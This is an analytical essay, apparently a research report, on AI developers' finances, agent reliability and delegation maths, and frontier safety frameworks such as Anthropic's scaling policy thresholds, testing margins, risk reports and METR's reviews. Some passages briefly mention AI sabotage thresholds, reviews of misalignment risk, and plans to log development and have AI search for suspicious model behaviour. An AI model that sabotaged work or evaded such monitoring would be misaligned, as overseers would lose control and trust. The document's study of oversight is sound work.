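Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, so the annualised growth rate fell from 36-fold to 4.6-fold. Over the year to the third quarter, revenue grew 12-fold, so a plan for tenfold growth would have been nearly right. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower quarter partly to stronger competition and expects growth to pick up again. A shortage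 of compute may also have held sales down, since Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its capacity.

Anthropic had sales of about $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and $41 million in all of 2023, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These are actual sales, which makes them better evidence than the yearly figures Amodei gave Patel, since his $9–10 billion for 2025 was an annualised rate.

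Anthropic amended its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, on 10 November. The amendment lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About half of the total, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Another $150–175 billion of possible spending has no fixed dollar commitment.

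An earlier report put the spending at $518 billion or more over a decade. That figure came from a confidential draft that counted obligations differently, so comparing the two totals does not show how fast the commitments grew. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, citing Reuters, says that about 80% of the spending in the draft either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of usage.

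Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In the prospectus, Anthropic expects its growth rate "to decline over time". It also warns that slower growth than expected could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). The company now offers discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend for several years, which passes some of the risk to them.

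About $381 billion of Anthropic's compute payments fall due in the three and a quarter years after September 2027, or $117 billion a year. Its other costs, excluding the donation charge, come to about $22 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. To cover both, Anthropic needs revenue of roughly $140 billion a year, about double its third-quarter rate of $68 billion. At that quarter's growth rate, revenue would double in less than six months.

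The company also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It expected another $84.6 billion from selling shares, and the final price was higher than that estimate assumed. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's rate, this money would cover the gap until about mid-2030. If revenue fell by half and other costs did not, it would last until about spring 2029.

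These rough calculations spread the payments evenly, leave out compute not yet under a fixed commitment, and assume that Anthropic raises no more money. But they suggest that Anthropic has followed Amodei's advice. Its fixed commitments look very large next to its current revenue, yet the company could survive a demand forecast that was wrong by well over a year. Most of that safety comes from investors' money, because its customers can still leave.

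### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned, and nearly half of its costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

A loss of that size doesn't prove that OpenAI ordered too much. Anthropic's compute bill fell from twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of it a year later, because revenue grew 14-fold while the bill grew less than fourfold. Amodei told Patel that a developer makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. By that account, much of Anthropic's improvement came from a surge in demand that it hadn't fully planned for. OpenAI could improve in the same way, but until it does, its spending depends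 on investors being willing to cover the shortfall.

Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending without working out the risks. He competes with these companies and offered no figures to support the charge.

### Buying more, or waiting

A developer that orders too little capacity loses more than one sale if the customer leaves for good. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that a developer short of compute has to limit usage, delay new customers or pay more for scarce capacity. If a missed sale loses 50 cents today and another dollar over the following years, the formula gives the 60th percentile, so the developer should order more than its central forecast. Ordering too little also hurts research, because in Amodei's model unexpected demand takes computers away from training. The company then makes more money now but may have a worse AI model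 to sell next year.

Patel pressed Amodei to go further. If Anthropic really had a country of geniuses, he argued, it wouldn't need to wait for drug companies or banks to hire them. The AI systems could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year would bring much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor were spending the trillion. Amodei granted some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

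Both men's conclusions depend on diffusion. Bolder spending is justified only if customers adopt new abilities about as fast as developers can build data centres, or if AI systems can earn money without waiting for customers. Anthropic's 12-fold growth suggests that customers can adopt them that fast, at least for programming and similar work. There is little evidence yet that AI systems can earn money without waiting for customers, since agents still struggle with open-ended projects.

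The case for caution depends on the assumptions that adoption could lag by years and that a developer can win back customers it loses in the meantime. The second assumption is more plausible while rivals are also short of compute. Anthropic's reserves should cover its present commitments if adoption lags by a year or two. They would not cover the five-year delay that Amodei considered possible but unlikely, unless revenue kept growing.

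## Building useful products on models that keep improving

A company that builds a product on someone else's model risks less than one that orders data centres, but it also has to guess how good the models will be when the product comes out. In an interview quoted in Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, said "We build for the model six months from now" and told founders to look for work that current models do badly. Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the finance software company Ramp, aims three to six months ahead. He said in Anthropic's *Office Hours* that a product designed for today's model may already be too late when it ships.

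If time horizons double every 131 days, models will handle tasks 2.6 times as long in six months as today's models can. The factor is 4.1 with METR's fastest doubling time and 1.8 with its original one. Building for the model of six months from now therefore means designing for tasks about two to four times as long as a model can do today.

### When the expected model is late

Claude Code is the standard example. When it launched in February 2025, it wrote perhaps 10% of the code of Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, according to the newsletter Product Tapas. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, an interview summary, says the product fit its market poorly for months because the model was not yet good enough. In Every's *Transcript*, Cherny said that it began to work for him with Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The head of Claude Code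 hasn't 'written a line of code'* that by June 2026 Cherny had not written any code by hand for about eight months.

This is one success, described by a man whose employer sells the models. Unlike a start-up, Anthropic could also pay for the slow months and knew more than outsiders about what it would release next.

A company that waits for a better model instead of building a workaround saves little if the forecast is right and can lose a lot if the model arrives late. Suppose a product needs a model that can handle tasks 2.6 times as long as today's, and a $105,000 workaround would let it start earning $15,000 a month now. If the better model arrives in six months, the workaround loses $15,000. With a doubling time of 207 days, the wait is nine and a half months and the workaround makes about $37,000. If the product depends on the 80% horizon for real work, which was doubling only every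 nineteen months by the estimate from OpenAI's data, the wait is over two years and the company gives up about $290,000 by skipping the workaround.

The comparison leaves out that old workarounds slow down later changes, a problem Ramp's engineers stress. Austin Ray, one of those engineers, called leaving workarounds out a bet on speed. The better model can also arrive earlier than expected. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

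Building a product that relies on future model improvements is safest where software can check the model's work. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction. A product that needs the next model to have better judgement is therefore a riskier investment than one that needs it to write better code.

### What to keep and what to throw away

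A workaround makes up for something the current model cannot do, so it loses value as models improve. Many early agents had a separate custom tool for each action, such as finding or opening a file. Claude Code does much of this with ordinary typed commands, though Cherny told Every that it still has about a dozen tools. He also said no part of its code was more than six months old. Ramp has removed its own workarounds "over and over again", in Sengottuvelu's words, because new models no longer needed them. He added that the product still has to work today, or the business won't survive to benefit from the next model.

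Tests built from users' real tasks are worth keeping. Ramp's engineers read individual traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, and compare them with the steps it should have taken. They also note where a model fails so they can retry those problems on the next model. General rankings are a poor substitute for such tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A company that switched its coding product from Fable to Astra because of the overall score might have made the product worse.

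The knowledge a company collects also remains useful after a model is replaced. Some teams at Ramp keep files of what they have learned about their code. An agent reads these files before reviewing changes, and the next model can read them too.

Permissions become more important as models improve, because people give better models more to do. If an agent makes half as many errors per task but does four times as many tasks, the number of errors doubles. Ramp gives its agents the access they need "but nothing more", such as keys that let them read a database without changing it. Before relying on a large piece of code written by Fable, Ramp ran it alongside its existing test system for weeks. Other products can keep earlier versions of each file, or hold a payment for an hour before sending it. The Ramp examples come from a customer story Anthropic published, so they show how a keen adopter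 works but not how often the approach fails.

### Why half the time is not good enough

An agent that completes half of its two-hour tasks does well on METR's chart, but few people would let it work unsupervised. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work out what it can do more reliably. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

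p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. This is what one would expect if a long task were a chain of steps and the agent could not recover from a mistake in any of them. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

h₈₀ = h · ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32h

By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of h and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

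The measured ratios are all below 0.32. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and those for OpenAI's agents are the rough October estimates derived earlier from two success rates.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | h | 0.32h | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
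| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, adjusted for errors in human times | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes | 0.17 |
| OpenAI's agents on real research tasks | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 0.12 |

Part of the shortfall comes from METR's curve, because a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten it. When METR counted every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to over two hours, making the 80% horizon nearly a quarter of the 50% horizon.

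Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents, which makes the 80% horizon 0.15h and seems to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. The value of k makes the most difference at high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 99% horizon of ten minutes if k is 1, and of 37 seconds if k is 0.6. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but it predicts 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability, the level that much useful work requires.

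A k below 1 does not prove that the risk falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so those still going are mostly working on easy ones. Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. For five leading models in METR's original data, these attempts suggest either that the risk rises during a task or that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. That result depends on assumptions the data cannot verify, and METR's newer data are less clear.

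The repeated attempts also show whether trying again is worthwhile. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of the sets of attempts in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. If every task had an even chance of success, three attempts and a perfect check of the results would finish 88% of the tasks. If half the tasks always succeeded and half always failed, three attempts would finish half of them, the same as one attempt. METR's data lie between these cases, so developers should learn which kinds of request their agent fails at and send those to a person.

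### When delegating pays

Take a two-hour task for someone whose time costs $100 an hour. A correct result is worth $300, so doing the task by hand leaves a gain of $100. An agent costs $5 per attempt, and checking its work takes half an hour, or $50. The checker notices 90% of failures and then does the task by hand. A failure that nobody notices produces nothing useful and costs $2,000. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average gain from delegating is

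300p + (1 − p) · (0.9 · 100 − 0.1 · 2,000) − 55 = 410p − 165

in dollars. At a success rate of 50% the gain is $40, so the person should do the task. At 80% it is $163 and the agent should. The two options are equal at 65%.

The next table shows how other decisions depend on the success rate. The waiting times assume that the agent succeeds half the time today and that its 50% horizon doubles every 131 days.

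| Decision | Success rate needed | Wait if k is 1 | Wait if k is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate and check, unnoticed error costs $200 | 37% | none | none |
| Delegate and check, unnoticed error costs $2,000 | 65% | 3 months | 5 months |
| Delegate and check, unnoticed error costs $20,000 | 93% | 14 months | 24 months |
| Delegate without checking, unnoticed error costs $2,000 | 97% | 20 months | 34 months |

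A better model can change the second decision within a few months, which supports Cherny's advice for work where errors do fairly little harm. On the same trend, the last two decisions take more than a year to change. Anyone waiting for a product that needs no human checking has to look much further ahead than six months.

Checking also has to stay as good as it was. Suppose the agent reaches 80% but the checker, used to seeing good work, now notices only 70% of failures. The gain drops to $79, less than the person would make doing the work by hand. TechRadar reported hidden mistakes in the work of OpenAI's agents, so this is a real danger.

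Making the agent free would lower the success rate needed in the main example only from 65% to 63%, while halving the checking time would lower it to 59%. For work like this, a product that speeds up checking by showing its sources or highlighting each change may help more than a cheaper model.

### The capability overhang

OpenAI described the capability overhang in two ways in January 2026. *Ending the Capability Overhang* looks at how typical users use AI tools, and *AI for self empowerment* looks at the value that people, businesses and countries get from them at scale. Use is easier to measure than value, and OpenAI measured it by counting reasoning tokens, which a model produces while it works towards an answer.

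Among people on the same $20-a-month plan, users at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. They used almost three times as many per message, and the rest of the difference came from sending more messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

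These figures compare light users with heavy users, so they don't measure the gap between how people use the models and what the models can do. Any popular product has heavy users. Tokens are also a doubtful measure of benefit, since a more efficient model needs fewer of them for the same answer. Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI equates more reasoning with more productivity and would itself gain most from the extra use. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but this could be because people whose jobs suit AI both use it more and save more time.

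Some of the gap is also sensible. By the reasoning in the delegation example, a worker is right not to hand over a task if the agent succeeds at it 80% of the time and unnoticed mistakes cost $20,000. Training that worker to use AI more would make things worse until either the agent or the checks on its work improve.

Price cannot explain the sevenfold gap, because everyone in that comparison pays the same. Lack of training and the tools' weak links to daily work probably explain some of it. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote that companies had only lightly integrated advanced tools into their workflows, according to Fortune (2026). Ramp's experience suggests that one solution can address both problems. Its agent, Inspect, works inside the chat program that staff already use, and it spread mainly because people saw colleagues use it mid-conversation. For staff who don't write code,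 Ramp built a separate tool with the technical details already set up.

Price matters more when comparing countries. Leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens per subscriber as lagging ones, but Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. OpenAI notes that subscribers in poorer countries may be unusually intensive users, because $20 is a larger share of income there. The averages cover only subscribers, so they leave out everyone who cannot afford the plan.

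Trust takes longest to build where errors do the most damage. A firm can run an agent alongside its existing process, as Ramp did with Fable's code, and count the mistakes before anyone depends on the results.

### Cheaper tokens and cheaper tasks

OpenAI estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI ability falls 40-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates five- to tenfold. Suppose a feature costs $10 per use and is worth $1. It would break even after 17 months if prices fell fivefold a year, and after seven and a half months if they fell 40-fold. A start-up that plans on the faster rate could run out of money if prices fall at the slower one.

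Price lists show the price per token, which can move in the opposite direction from the cost of a finished task. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, the total cost fell even though the price per token nearly tripled. When a new model reasons for longer at the same price per token, the task costs more.

Buyers should compare models by their cost per correct result, including the cost of checking. Suppose one model costs $5 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs $9 and succeeds 90% of the time. Before checking, each costs $10 per success. If having a person check each attempt costs $50, the first model costs $110 per success and the second about $66.

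Customers who always move to the newest model may see no savings, because the steep price drops apply to abilities that are no longer new. Ramp wants its staff to stay on the newest models and sets no spending limits, but for jobs that run without human direction, it uses cheaper models and cheaper ways of running them.

### When the model changes

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Many users protested. Some had built their working routines around the older model, and others had grown attached to its manner and found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. GPT-5 was better on most benchmarks, but those benchmarks did not measure how well a model fit users' routines or whether they liked its manner.

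When a developer retires a model, businesses whose software depends on it have to repeat their tests, rewrite their instructions and explain the changes to customers. The old instructions may produce a different format or tone with the new model, and a higher average score can hide failures on tasks the old model handled. Ramp tries to keep its features and staff from depending too closely on one model's behaviour.

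Replacing models frequently also wastes what users have learned. Someone who spends ten hours learning a model's quirks and then saves ten minutes every working day needs 60 working days, or nearly three months, to recover the time. But Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Skills that carry over to new models, such as describing a task clearly and checking the result, are a better use of learning time. Developers could reduce the burden by giving long notice and keeping the old model available while people test the new one.

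### Choosing what to build

One sign of a real need is that people put up with an unsuitable tool to meet it. At Anthropic, a data scientist learned to open a terminal, the text window that programmers type commands into, just to query databases with Claude Code. Within a week the whole data science team was doing the same, which led to Cowork, a separate product. Product developers can look for this kind of evidence now, but they can only guess at needs that depend on a future model.

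OpenAI describes a use that depends little on future improvements in AI models. Fleurique Franke, a Dutch doctor with about 4,300 patients, built a version of ChatGPT that drafts replies to them from national guidelines. She approves each draft before it goes to a patient, so she can check it against the guidelines and correct mistakes before they do harm. She estimates that this saves a third of her time, though the figure comes from OpenAI's promotional material. Her patients can benefit from quicker replies without using AI themselves.

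Companies will not build products for every use that meets these tests. IFP, an American think tank, argues that AI will advance fastest in fields with plenty of data, answers that are quick to verify and few obstacles to deployment. The most important problems are often in other fields. Markets may neglect treatments that nobody can patent, for example, or tools that repeat scientific studies to check whether the results hold. For these to help people beyond the first paying customers, governments and charities would have to pay for them.

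IFP also gives an example of a project to prepare for now and build later. Proving mathematically that the software in power grids and other critical infrastructure is secure would be extremely expensive today, but better coding models could suddenly make it affordable. IFP therefore recommends tracking how well models can do this work, and fixing the slow government purchasing rules that would delay new software even after the models are ready.

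## Releasing models whose abilities change quickly

Before releasing a model, its developer has to decide who gets it, which tests to run first and which safeguards to use. The faster models improve, the sooner those decisions go out of date.

### Releasing in small steps

OpenAI made the best-known argument for early and frequent release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement from February 2023. It argued that releasing gradually stronger systems gives people, institutions and lawmakers time to understand AI and adapt to it. The company would also learn from how people used each system, since nobody can foresee every use and misuse in the lab. OpenAI added that it would change its plans considerably if the harms of release, such as helping malicious people, came to outweigh the benefits.

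If time horizons double every four months, a developer that releases a model every three months increases them 1.7-fold with each release, while one that releases once a year increases them eightfold. Users reach the same level after a year either way, so frequent releases do not slow progress, but they give users four chances to adjust instead of one.

In November 2025, OpenAI still wrote that society finds ways to "co-evolve with the technology", and it wanted AI of about that year's level to spread everywhere with little extra regulation. But it also wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them. It gave no test for deciding when a system is close to superintelligence.

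Learning from use works when people notice mistakes and can fix them. OpenAI draws a comparison with cybersecurity, where standards, monitoring and emergency teams reduced the risks of the internet to a level that society could live with. But nobody can recall an engineered virus the way a company can repair a hacked server. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A developer cannot safely release a model to find out whether it helps people make such weapons.

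Ordinary use also reveals little about rare harms. Suppose a model completes n tasks without causing a disaster, and each task carries the same small risk p. The largest risk that would still give such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Even after a model completes ten million tasks without harm, the risk of disaster per task could still be three in ten million. At that rate, a billion more tasks would lead to about 300 disasters. The safety record also starts again with each new model, and new models now come out quickly. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos came out just two months after Claude Opus 4.6.

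METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and accepted its conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR would probably have rejected this conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it was persuaded by evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. This evidence came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

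### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is meant to specify in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous without stronger safeguards. The developer names a type of harm, sets a capability threshold for it and tests models against the threshold. If a model has reached the threshold, or might have, the developer adds the safeguards that the framework specifies for that threshold.

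Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. One applies to models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. For these models, Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), vetted access for users who need an exemption, and rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards. A higher threshold applies to models that could substitute for the few hundred specialists able to design new weapons of this kind. The remaining two cover models in a position to sabotage important work and models that dramatically speed up research.

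None of the four covers cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi understands the argument that such attacks are not catastrophic enough but still finds the omission odd. OpenAI's framework does cover them, with levels called High and Critical. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026. Less than seven months later, it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

Tests of a model's abilities become less useful when models improve quickly. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in August that it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains. METR had the same problem with Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* suggests that the real security risk may be that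 evaluation methods improve more slowly than the models.

Published assessments also go out of date quickly. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why the International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, needed updates between its yearly editions. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since January.

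### The margin that a testing interval requires

Suppose a developer tests its models every T months and needs another S months to put stronger safeguards in place. It starts work on them when a test result reaches an alarm level A. In the worst case, an ability is just below A at one test, so the developer finds out T months later and finishes the safeguards S months after that. If the ability doubles every D months, it has grown by a factor of 2^((T + S)/D) in the meantime. To have the safeguards ready before the ability reaches a dangerous level H, the developer needs

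A ≤ H · 2^(−(T + S)/D)

With a doubling time of four months, close to METR's figure of 131 days, an ability grows 2.8-fold between tests six months apart and 1.7-fold between tests three months apart. If the safeguards are ready, the alarm level can be as high as 35% of the dangerous level with six-month testing and 59% with three-month testing. If the developer still has to build the safeguards, the alarm level has to be much lower.

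| Time between tests | Time to build safeguards | Growth before they are ready | Highest safe alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | 1.7× | 59% |
| 6 months | none | 2.8× | 35% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 2.8× | 35% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 4.8× | 21% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 4.8× | 21% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8× | 12.5% |

If danger began at a time horizon of 40 hours, a developer in the last row would have to start work on safeguards at five hours. Testing twice as often would raise that starting point to only about eight and a half hours, because most of the remaining delay comes from the safeguards.

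Some safeguards take longer than six months to put in place. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible in the next one to two years, when powerful AI may arrive. An ability that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years. No test result could give enough warning for a safeguard that takes that long, so a developer would have to start work based on a forecast, as it does with data centres.

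Errors in the tests also reduce the margin. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the upper end of its confidence interval was 66 hours. If the true ability may be 5.5 times the measured one, the developer has to divide the alarm level by 5.5. When tests are six months apart and safeguards are ready in advance, this lowers the alarm level from 35% to about 6% of the dangerous level. An error of that size reduces the margin as much as leaving almost ten more months between tests.

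A wide margin can lead a developer to restrict users long before it needs to. Suppose the developer sets the alarm at 12.5% of the dangerous level, and progress then slows to one doubling every seven months. An ability at the alarm level would take three doublings, or 21 months, to become dangerous. Safeguards that were finished and put in place after six months would restrict users for 15 months before they were needed.

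If progress speeds up instead, the margin shrinks fast. Doubling the pace halves the doubling time and squares the growth between tests, so a 2.8-fold increase over six months becomes an eightfold one. Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research therefore affects the other three thresholds, because it concerns the growth rate their margins depend on.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but abilities increase in steps as new models arrive. After a large jump, a model can exceed both the alarm level and the danger level before the next scheduled test, even when tests are frequent. Developers therefore need to test each new model before anyone relies on it, in addition to any regular schedule.

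### From fixed intervals to risk reports

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months, so the three-month rule was stricter.

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that testing so often would leave its teams too little time to improve the tests. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* presented the new version of the policy as the result of a year's experience. The longer interval may well have been sensible. At today's pace, the extra three months use up another factor of 1.7 of the safety margin, but better tests could save more than that if the existing ones can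 be wrong by a factor of five.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The third version, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, removed this unconditional pledge. Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if one stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

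Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It can resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It has also made commitments for cases where it is confident that competitors are following the same safety recommendations. None of these commitments requires a pause when developers are in a close race and cannot check each other's safeguards, which is also when they are most likely to rush their tests. The policy allows Anthropic to pause even when it isn't required to, and it did so more than once in 2026.

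Anthropic has replaced the old promise with more disclosure. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

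Just before a new risk report comes out, the previous one may describe models as they were seven months earlier. An ability that doubles every four months grows 3.4-fold in that time. The separate analyses can fill part of the gap, but for internal models the 30-day period starts only when Anthropic itself decides that the risk has risen.

Anthropic also redefined the pace of research that counts as dangerous. In an earlier version of the policy, it estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and set the threshold at two years of such growth in a single year, or roughly 1,000-fold. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic then clarified that it meant the rate at which models' abilities improve.

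The version in force since July can be met in two ways. The first is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if progress is twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. For the second, automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up progress even more. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate means it grows 81-fold a year.

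Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this threshold and the one for new biological and chemical weapons among the parts of the policy that had changed since the previous report. Zvi objects that developers will change a threshold when crossing it seems harmless. The change from compute to abilities is easy to defend, since abilities cause the harm. But a developer that can change a threshold when it is about to reach it has less reason to prepare early.

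### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's August report covered its models up to 15 July. In the public version, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two.

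METR reviewed this part of the report with access to the private version. In November, it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

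*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Cotra, who had read METR's later findings, wrote that Anthropic now appeared to have crossed it.

Risk can still be low when a threshold is crossed, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. Measurement also can't settle whether Anthropic's acceleration is 1.97 or 2, since METR's confidence interval for it runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A developer that waits for a clear measurement above 2 leaves itself no margin. If the safeguards for this threshold take months to build, Anthropic needed to start on them when its acceleration was well below 2.

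METR published its review 113 days after the date the August report covered. If abilities double every four months, they nearly double in that time. Anthropic had also finished training two more internal models by then. A review this late can improve the next report but has little influence on how the company uses the models under review.

Anthropic changed its position in the prospectus for its share offering. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. In the system card (the safety document published with a model) for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold,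 though it was uncertain.

Basing a decision on expected models fits the need for a margin, because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is done. But outsiders cannot check such a decision. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Anthropic also had METR remove forecasts for future models from its published assessment.

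Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to plans for logging all critical AI development and having AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The plans also include ambitious security research and internal testers who are better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its reward programme combined. Any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold must go to an outside reviewer. Anthropic named no such model in November, so it is unclear whether this requirement already applies.

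The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewers can see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. METR's study of acceleration drew on far more data and probably came closer to the truth, but it was redacted, so readers have to take more of it on trust.

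Anthropic's policy sets better terms for the full reviews the company plans. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they can publish any concern that does not disclose confidential information. They must also assess whether the redactions are justified. This would at least let a reviewer tell the public when a company has redacted too much.

### Holding back a model or one of its functions

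Anthropic chose a staged release for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access through Project Glasswing to companies and organisations responsible for important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Other customers had access only to weaker models, but many still benefited because they use the software that those organisations were repairing.

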